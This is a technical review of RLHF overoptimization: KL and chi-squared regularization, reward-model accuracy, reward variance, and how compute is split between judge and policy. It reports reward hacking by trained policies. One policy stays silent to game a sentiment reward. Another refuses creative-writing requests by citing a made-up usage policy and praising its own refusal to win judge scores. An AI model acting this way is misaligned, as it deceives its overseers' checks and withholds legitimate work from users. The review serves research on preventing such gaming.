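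Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, produce heavy-tailed scores. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. When the team searched for text that maximized Starling's score, the best result was only about 1.9 points above average, and the Llama model was extremely unlikely to generate it. Using that text in 1% of responses would raise average reward by about 0.02 points and KL divergence from the Llama model by 13 nats.

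The results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is not the usual cause of overoptimization, although only two reward models were tested and the search could not cover every possible text. Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not cause overoptimization, so Kwa and colleagues think it more likely happens because real errors depend on quality. A developer could address that dependence by improving the reward model.

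### A reference policy that imitates people

A KL penalty also depends on the reference policy, a network trained mainly to predict human text, being worth staying close to. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The KL from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is good by the usual training measure. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the people, because it sometimes takes the harmful action and they never do.

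The paper's main theorem is about an ideal imitator that uses every computable explanation of people's past behaviour and gives simpler explanations more weight. When something unprecedented happens, this imitator must assign some probability to people switching to a simple new way of behaving. Maximizing a reward can be one of those ways, since a short program can describe it. A policy that switches to maximizing reward therefore adds to its KL divergence from the imitator only once.

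The description lengths of the reward and the unprecedented event, plus a few other terms, set an upper bound on that penalty. The bound does not depend on how long the policy continues or how safely the people behaved. More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

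One experiment tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. Its total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing so that the student would also say nothing. It used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added little KL divergence.

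In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the original model beat the 20-nat policy 89% of the time and the 10-nat policy 85% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make the silence less frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider the KL of a whole conversation, because the average per token can be low even when behaviour has changed permanently.

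The experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple to describe, because silence was simple for reasons other than maximizing reward. Advocates of better reward models could also point out that a developer who noticed the problem could give empty replies a score of zero. The theorem is harder to dismiss when policies can find strategies that no developer anticipated, although the theorem concerns an idealized imitator that nobody can build.

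As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns. If one of the models is true, any policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that KL divergence of the people. The probabilities may add up to less than one, in which case the system sometimes has to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test the imitator because no one knows how to build a practical version.

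### An accurate reward model with a bad policy

Low error in a reward model does not guarantee a good policy either, even with a KL penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* with an example that has one prompt and four possible responses. Here are the probabilities and rewards if the developer has 1,000 comparisons.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
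|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent but rare | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Bad and rare | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Bad and common | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

The developer draws both responses in each comparison from the reference policy. There is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in any of the comparisons. If so, the learned reward, which reverses the two rare responses, fits the data exactly as well as the true reward, and training may produce either. The learned reward is wrong on only one in a thousand responses from the reference policy.

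With a KL penalty at β = 0.05, the optimal policy for the learned reward gives the rare bad response 96% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy and 0.5 for always giving the safe response. Testing on fresh responses from the reference policy would be unlikely to reveal the problem unless the sample was large enough to include the rare bad response.

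The example is deliberately unfavourable, with only two reward functions and an unlucky choice between them. A few comparisons involving the rare responses would probably correct it, which is a reason to label the current policy's responses. A β of 0.15 would also work well, giving a true reward of 0.47, but that setting can't be identified from the data. Huang and colleagues extend the failure to every β with a more elaborate construction.

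### Chi-squared penalties

Huang and colleagues propose penalizing distance more steeply with a measure based on the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. It uses the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities, while KL uses the logarithm of that ratio. Their *coverage coefficient* is

C(π) = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses that the policy generates

The coefficient equals 1 for the reference policy and, in the usual scaling, 1 plus the χ² divergence for any other policy. Always giving the safe response has a coefficient of 2 and a KL of 0.7 nats. Always giving the rare bad response has a coefficient of 2,000 but a KL of only 7.6 nats.

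The coefficient limits how much worse a reward model can be on a new policy's responses than on the reference policy's. Averaging an error over the new policy is the same as averaging the error times π/π_ref over the reference policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √(C(π) × mean squared error under π_ref)

The mean squared error in the example is 0.001. For the policy that always gives the safe response, the average error is therefore at most √0.002, or about 0.04. For the policy that always gives the rare bad response, the limit is √2, which leaves room for the actual error of 1. (Huang and colleagues state the result for differences between scores.)

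The χPO algorithm makes a small change to DPO. It replaces the log ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to penalizing both χ² and KL divergence. The next table applies this formula to the four responses, using the same incorrect reward for both methods.

| β | Rare bad response, KL only | True reward, KL only | Rare bad response, χ² and KL | True reward, χ² and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
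| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.37 | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.00 | 1.2% | 0.49 |

The combined penalty is too conservative at high β and gives up some true reward. At low β, it still lets the policy prefer the safe response to the common bad one, while limiting how often the policy gives the rare bad one.

The main theorem shows that, with a suitable β, the policy χPO learns falls short of any other policy's true reward by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the bound. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the highest coverage coefficient of any policy it could have learned, so one poorly covered policy can make the guarantee useless.

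The theorem assumes that the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons come from the reference policy, the network can represent the optimum, and the scores implied by the policy stay within a known range. The limit contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of true rewards, so a 5-point range multiplies it by about 22,000. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to find the best β from the data. The theorem also doesn't guarantee finding responses that the comparisons hardly cover, even if they are excellent.

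The responses being compared often don't come from the reference policy. Those in the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, come from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper's method trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses that are likely under all of them. It has a similar coverage guarantee and doesn't require knowing where the responses came from. However, the proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, not neural networks that generalize between them.

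A χ² penalty would also prevent the extreme exploit from the heavy-tail calculation. A policy that produces that response once in a thousand attempts has a coverage coefficient of about a million. With β = 0.05, the penalty β · C(π) would be about 50,000 points, while the reward would rise by only 1,000. The best policy under this penalty would produce the response about once in 100,000 attempts. But χ² cannot correct the reference policy's mistakes, because a policy that copies a flawed reference policy exactly has the lowest possible penalty under both measures.

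### Limits on what a policy encounters

For an agent that takes many actions, a small change at each step can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

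They therefore measure divergence between *occupancy measures*, the distributions of situations and actions that each policy encounters over time. Their theorem assumes that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r under the reference policy's occupancy measure, and that the new policy never reaches anything the reference policy could not. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

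Each improvement is measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy rises by 0.9 standard deviations, true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If this lower bound is negative, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement in true reward.

For a single-turn chatbot, raising one response's probability from 1% to 50% and shrinking all the others in proportion gives a χ² of about 24. At r = 0.8, the proxy reward would then have to rise by nearly 3 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in true reward. A developer also needs to estimate r, which requires some measure of true reward on the reference policy's behaviour.

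Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no limit on action distributions alone can guarantee improvement. But for a single-turn chatbot, the whole response counts as one action, so action and occupancy limits are the same. The two limits differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. The next table shows median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better.

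| Training method | Insulin control (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy reward, KL on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy reward, χ² on occupancy | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −43.4 | not tested |

For insulin control, the occupancy penalty achieved most of the improvement possible from training on the true reward, while the KL penalty on actions achieved none. For the language model, the χ² penalty beat the KL penalty by only 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could not identify without measuring true reward.

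In a follow-up, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this guarantee is weak against the worst reward consistent with the correlation. They calculate that worst case exactly and train against it. With the proxy improvement in standard deviations, their guarantee is

true improvement ≥ r · proxy improvement − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy improvement)²)

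In the example with r = 0.8, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.38 to 0.46 standard deviations. The new policies also had better worst-case returns than those from the earlier method. Like the earlier guarantee, the new one depends on the assumed correlation and does not cover behaviour that the reference policy never produces.

### Why each approach needs the other

The inequality from Huang and colleagues multiplies the reward model's mean squared error by the policy's coverage coefficient, so halving the error lets a developer allow twice the coefficient under the same bound. But a small error does not protect a policy that concentrates on responses the reference policy almost never gives, because the coefficient can then reach thousands or millions. If the error is large, limiting the coefficient protects the policy only by preventing most useful changes.

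Similarly, a KL limit caps the gain from false reward only if the reward model's errors have light tails or its scores have modest bounds. A reward model's average test accuracy predicts its accuracy in training only if the optimizer keeps to responses like those in the test. Improving the reward model can meet the first condition, and restraining the optimizer can meet the second. Cohen and colleagues identify a further condition, that the reference policy is trustworthy, which neither approach ensures.

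The guarantees for learning from comparisons also define true reward as whatever produced the labelers' preferences, so they leave out errors in the labelers' judgement, as the 2022 experiment does. The worst-case limits are too loose to show whether a particular project would gain more from reducing the reward error or the coverage coefficient, so the choice depends on experiments with trained policies.

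## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

People who favor spending effort on the reward model assume that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Developers usually check static accuracy, the share of response pairs in a fixed test set for which the reward model scores the better response higher. This takes little compute because nobody has to train a policy. But static accuracy depends only on which score is higher, not on how far apart the scores are or whether the policy would ever write either response.

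### Why a perfect ranking can train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly when *reward variance* is low. Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt, so it is low when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write.

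Reinforcement learning adjusts a response's probability according to its *advantage*, which is its score minus the policy's average score. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, their advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Here is an invented case with three responses.

| | Policy's probability | True quality | Accurate model's score | Flawed model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
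| Poor | 40% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Fair | 40% | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Good | 20% | 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.508 | 0.24 |
| Variance of the score | | | 0.000056 | 0.146 |

The flawed model swaps the two worse responses, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrong. If the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each response, each weight changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. For the good response, this rate is 0.2 × 0.012 = 0.0024 with the accurate model and 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.152 with the flawed one. When all three responses are counted, true quality at first rises 28 times as fast with the flawed model.

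With a KL penalty, the difference persists however long training runs. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the accurate reward model still gives the good response only 25% of the time, while the optimal policy under the flawed one gives it almost always. A developer could fix this by lowering β, but would first have to notice how close together the accurate model's scores are.

The theorem of Razin and colleagues covers ordinary language models trained in very small steps with exact gradients. The time needed to raise average reward, whether true or proxy, by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. The variances in the example differ by a factor of about 2,600, so the minimum times differ by a factor of about 14. The theorem gives only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

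Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose another policy gives the good response only once in 10,000 attempts and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The flawed model's variance falls from 0.146 to 0.0026, and nearly all of what remains comes from scoring the poor response above the fair one, so training would lower true quality at first. Razin and colleagues prove a general version for simplified policies, in which each of two reward models trains one of two families of policies quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly.

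Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however close together the scores are.

### What happened in training

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. Five proxy reward models differed in how many of their training comparisons used the policy's own responses. The team made a sixth by dividing the gold model's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept the ranking perfect but removed most of the separation between scores on those prompts.

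Training on the sixth reward model raised gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the gold reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the proxies. But with a proxy, gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes then fell.

The team repeated the experiment in three other setups with Pythia-1B. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each property of the six reward models and the gain in gold reward after one epoch.

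| Setup | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward model's data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

Accuracy was a poor predictor in every setup, and reward variance was a strong predictor only in the first. Six reward models is a small sample for a correlation, and the artificial one is partly why the correlations for accuracy are negative. The combined measure predicted best in every setup, which makes sense because variance affects how fast the policy moves and accuracy affects whether it moves in a useful direction.

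Accurate reward models look better when compared by KL divergence from the starting policy instead of by training time. Razin and colleagues found that they typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL. A developer who can train only briefly may therefore prefer a reward model with more separation, while a developer who wants to limit drift has more reason to choose the accurate model and train for longer.

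### Whether rescaling removes the problem

If the scores are too close together, a developer could multiply them by a constant. Standard GRPO does something similar for each prompt by dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the three-response example, this gives the good response an advantage of 1.60 with the accurate model and 1.99 with the flawed one. True quality then rises 1.8 times as fast with the accurate model, so rescaling reverses the earlier result.

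Razin and colleagues doubt that rescaling works so well in practice. When reward variance is low, the gradient estimated from samples may be mostly noise, and rescaling amplifies the noise too. In their preliminary tests, multiplying the rewards did not change the trends. This is weak evidence about GRPO, because they used the Adam optimizer, which already adjusts for the overall size of the gradient. So multiplying every reward by a constant would probably have changed little except the balance with the KL penalty.

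The main experiments normalized rewards with one average and one standard deviation for all prompts, which could not restore the separation on the half of the prompts where the sixth model's scores had shrunk. GRPO could have, because it normalizes each prompt separately, but the team used it only in a different experiment, with four public reward models. It is therefore still unknown whether GRPO would overcome the low variance of a perfectly accurate reward model.

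In the GRPO runs, the reward model GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised Pythia-1B's gold reward by 0.131, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 0.067. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.150 and 0.159 respectively, so the better choice of reward model depended somewhat on the policy. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma did better despite having lower reward variance and a lower benchmark score. The two reward models were equally accurate on the policy's own responses, so something that none of these measures captures must have mattered.

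Rescaling also cannot correct pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. Suppose two responses' true scores differ by 0.01, and the reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. The model will put them in the wrong order 24% of the time, and rescaling will give those mistakes as much weight as the correct orderings.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter judge with strong accuracy on a fixed test set gave nearly constant scores within each group of responses during GRPO. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge varied its scores more and trained the best policy in the comparison. The evidence is thin, with eight groups of four responses and a final evaluation on 100 prompts, but it suggests that how far apart a judge scores different responses still matters under GRPO.

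### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Several studies have directly compared reward models' static accuracy with the results of optimizing against them. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. Later work found that accuracy usually helps but predicts the outcome poorly. The next section covers a 2026 reversal between reasoning and answer-only judges.

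Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly.

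Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of test comparisons, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues expected the difference, since best-of-n is a milder and more stable form of optimization. The design probably overstates how well accuracy predicts the ratio, because the reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in label noise.

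Even so, reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. If errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, accuracy would determine how much of the gain in proxy reward was real. At 75% accuracy, for example, each point gained in proxy reward would bring half a point of gold reward. Several pairs of proxy and gold models in the best-of-n experiments did not fit this pattern. With one gold model, gold reward hardly fell as optimization increased, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

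The most informative test pairs also differed between the methods. Accuracy on pairs of middling and bad responses was the best predictor of best-of-n results. For PPO, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs of very good and middling responses, presumably because PPO moved the policy further towards high-scoring responses. A benchmark full of obviously bad answers may therefore be a reasonable guide for best-of-n but a poor one for reinforcement learning.

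Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgements in place of a gold model. They trained the same language model with different reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. When all the candidates do well on a benchmark, the small remaining differences may reflect quirks of the test, so this result doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

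*RewardBench 2* requires a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Its scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results but are less useful for PPO once a reward model is decent.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) report the weakest correlations in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four policies with each of 13 public reward models and ran every combination three times. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the prompts used for training. These 13 reward models came from different developers and differed in much more than label noise, unlike those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, so they resemble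 the options a developer actually chooses from.

Even for best-of-n, a more accurate reward model may not select better outputs when accuracy is far from perfect. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that retraining a reward model for image captions on the policy's own verified outputs improved caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy.

### Errors that do little harm

Every misranked pair lowers static accuracy equally, but Shang and colleagues show that some errors hardly affect training and others speed it up. If a response scores below the policy's average, training generally makes it less likely, so the size of the error in its score matters little. The main exception is a response that should have received the highest reward.

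An error in the reward model can help training when it steers the policy away from mediocre responses. Suppose the best response scores 1, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and all others score −1, and the policy produces them with probabilities of 1%, 10% and 89%. The average score is −0.80. Multiplying probability by advantage gives 0.018 for the best response and 0.16 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre response gains probability about nine times as fast. The policy can then settle on it and take a very long time to find the best one. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, only the best response scores above average, and the policy moves towards it directly.

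This also affects verifiable rewards. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two checkable constraints. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both could then work better, as long as the policy sometimes produced such responses by chance.

For learned rewards, a proposed measure called *harm-aware accuracy* ignores a misranking if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its best correlations were still below 0.4, so ignoring these misrankings is evidently not enough to predict how a policy will turn out.

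### What "better" should mean

A reward model used for training should be accurate on the responses that the policy currently writes. In the main experiment by Razin and colleagues, training a reward model only on the policy's own responses instead of the dataset's raised its accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on the dataset's from 76.2% to 63.0%. A static benchmark would have ranked the wrong model higher, because reward models that did well only on the dataset's responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

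Wen and colleagues found less benefit from testing on the policy's responses. Doing so lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and raised it only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. Both teams sampled the responses before training began, so neither measured how accurate the reward models were on what the policy wrote later.

A reward model should also separate good responses from bad ones. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are, but not whether better responses get higher scores. Of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gains in gold reward.

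One part of *RewardBench 2* comes closer to measuring useful separation. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Two reward models with overall scores of 75.5 and 76.1 scored 67.4 and 88.3 on this part. However, the answers are fixed, so this part does not measure how well a reward model separates a particular policy's responses.

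Finally, a reward model should rarely give a bad response a very high score. Accuracy is nearly useless for checking this, since overrating a response by 4 points counts as one mistake, and so can overrating it by 0.1. Frick and colleagues test for it indirectly by applying best-of-n to 32 responses per prompt and comparing the reward model's best result at any n with its result at n = 32. If the result at n = 32 is lower, the larger sample contained responses that the reward model overrated. Many reward models showed such a drop on a set of coding problems.

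But best-of-32 reaches a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, so it can miss errors that appear under heavier optimization. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores for responses the starting policy almost never produces have little effect on training, but their guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. For a short run, a developer can reasonably test the reward model on samples from the starting policy. For a long run, the developer would need to repeat the test on new samples as the policy changes, using fresh human judgements or a reliable check to identify which high scores are mistakes.

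## How to divide compute and parameters between reward model and policy

A reward model scores every response the policy writes during training, so a larger one makes every step take more compute. A developer with a fixed compute budget could instead train a larger policy or run training for longer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov) varies the sizes of both networks and the strength of regularization, which makes it the most direct comparison so far between better reward models and more conservative optimization. However, all of its main results depend on another language model's ratings, and they don't reduce to a simple ratio.

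### One setup for both approaches

The task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer. The reward models were *judges*, language models that read two stories and pick the better one. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies had 0.6 to 8 billion. All were Qwen3 models.

Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model as a gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then froze it and trained the smaller judges on its labels for about 21,800 pairs.

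Each smaller judge came in two versions. The *answer-only* version outputs A or B immediately and was trained by supervised fine-tuning. The *reasoning* version writes an analysis before giving its verdict and was trained by GRPO, with a reward when the verdict matched the gold judge's. The two versions therefore differ in training method as well as format.

The policies learned by *online DPO*, which replaces DPO's fixed set of comparisons with new ones. The current policy writes two new responses to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy is updated on that pair before it writes more. The judge compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the trainer dropped pairs on which the verdicts cancelled out. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

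loss = −ln σ(β · Δ)

Δ = ln[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − ln[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The margin Δ measures how much training has favoured the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The pressure to widen it is proportional to σ(−β · Δ), which starts at one half and falls to one quarter when β · Δ reaches ln 3, or about 1.1. At β = 0.1 that happens at a margin of 11 nats, and at β = 0.002 it takes 549 nats. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move much further before the pressure fades.

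Most runs used β = 0.02 and lasted about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with others, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 Elo corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

### Larger reward models

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger answer-only judges produced better policies even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. The gold rating, averaged over each run's five best evaluations, was 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. Results with reasoning judges also improved with size, but less regularly, and the 8-billion-parameter judge (1488) did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1437).

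Earlier results with PPO were less encouraging. The 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO that lowered β for its larger reward models trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. In best-of-16 sampling, the larger reward model improved average performance by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. After PPO, the policy trained against the larger reward model averaged 62.8 on the full set of benchmarks, and the other averaged 62.2. Most of that difference came from grade-school mathematics, where they scored 58% and 53%. With a broader mix of preference data, the gap between the two sizes was only 0.2 points.

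The results probably differ in part because the policies were evaluated differently. In the creative-writing experiment, the gold judge both labeled the smaller judges' training data and rated the policies, so improving a smaller judge's agreement with the gold judge could raise the policy's ratings. The 2024 benchmarks covered factual knowledge, coding and safety, which a reward model trained on general preferences captures only partly.

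The POLAR experiments by Dou and colleagues offer a more regular trend, but for a different quantity. For five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the validation loss in label-free pretraining followed

loss = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

loss = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342)

where N is the number of parameters and C is the training compute. Doubling N lowers the loss by 2.9%, and doubling C lowers it by 2.3%. A developer can use these formulas to plan the pretraining of a larger reward model. They don't predict how much better the resulting policy will be.

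The reward model's 1.8-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions performed similarly on preference tests, but PPO produced better policies with the larger one. The gain was about 0.6 points for two of the four policies, 1.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and 3.6 for Llama-3.1-8B.

But training method mattered more than size. With InternLM3-8B as the policy, enlarging a conventional reward model from 1.8 to 7 billion parameters raised the average score from 57.6 to 59.7. Keeping it at 1.8 billion parameters but adding reference answers and label-free pretraining raised the score to 62.6. The small POLAR model also trained better policies than a conventional reward model with 72 billion parameters in all four cases, though it had the advantage of reference answers.

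A larger judge can make the policy worse. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions with judges of four sizes. A small classifier extracted each verdict from the judge's internal representation. The policy's score rose from 0.562 with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge to 0.643 with 1.7 billion, then fell to 0.588 with 4 billion and 0.506 with 8 billion. The low reward variance discussed in the previous section may explain the decline.

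### Judges that reason before answering

In the creative-writing experiment, reasoning judges of every size agreed with the gold judge on the fixed test set more often than answer-only judges did, but the policies trained with them got lower ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The table gives the peak rating with the answer-only judge minus the peak with the reasoning judge.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead, Elo | 95% interval |
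|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the intervals exclude zero, but the intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge type, so results could vary more between runs than the intervals indicate.

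The policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, by an average of 130 Elo compared with 60. The run that fell from 803 to 501 was clearly overoptimized, since the judge's own rating of the policy rose by 163 Elo over the same steps.

Training the judge for longer did not always help either. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy was 59.7% at the start, 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy than the 300-step version. This is a single comparison, but it suggests testing earlier versions of a judge before training it further.

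Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite ranking. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, and their trained judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Over training, policies trained with answer-only judges earned higher rewards from those judges but lower ones from the gold judge. Llama-3.1-8B reached a high gold score when trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but not with a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. The gold judge also gave higher scores to policies whose training judges reasoned at greater length. More inference compute per verdict seemed to help more than additional judge parameters.

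But the Llama policy earned its high score by refusing the request, claiming that the request violated a made-up usage policy, and adding an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate. This also worked when GPT-4.1 was the judge, and the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The additional inference compute produced a judge that agreed better with the gold judge, but the policy then found a weakness that both judges shared.

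In each experiment, the better-rated policies came from judges that used the gold judge's format (answer-only in the first, reasoning in the second). Raychev and colleagues suggest that their answer-only judges and gold judge may have shared preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models, but they did not test this.

The training methods also differed. The successful reasoning judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before GRPO, and Liu and colleagues found this step essential. The reasoning judges in the creative-writing experiment couldn't do this because their gold judge gave only verdicts. So the two experiments don't show whether reasoning makes a judge better or worse for training.

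### What weaker regularization did

Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with an answer-only judge at five regularization strengths, from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002. The peak gold rating was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1122 at β = 0.002. Weaker regularization generally raised the gold rating along with the judge's own rating, although β = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Supporters of better reward models would expect this pattern when the reward is good enough for the length of the run.

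The sweep was an easy test for weak regularization because it used an answer-only judge, and policies trained with such judges declined less after their peaks. Nobody repeated it with a reasoning judge, where a higher β might have prevented more harm. The runs were also shorter than the main ones, and a policy at β = 0.1 learns more slowly. Its rating reached 378 at the last evaluation, slightly above the peak of 357 in the analysis that matched ratings with KL, so it may still have been improving. The stored KL values were smoothed, so they can't show how far a policy can safely move.

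Lowering β requires no additional compute, and here it raised Elo by 765 points. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised it by 163 points. The ratings may come from different sets of matches, so the gains are not strictly comparable. Even so, a developer who compares judge sizes at a single badly chosen β could draw the wrong conclusion about how to allocate compute.

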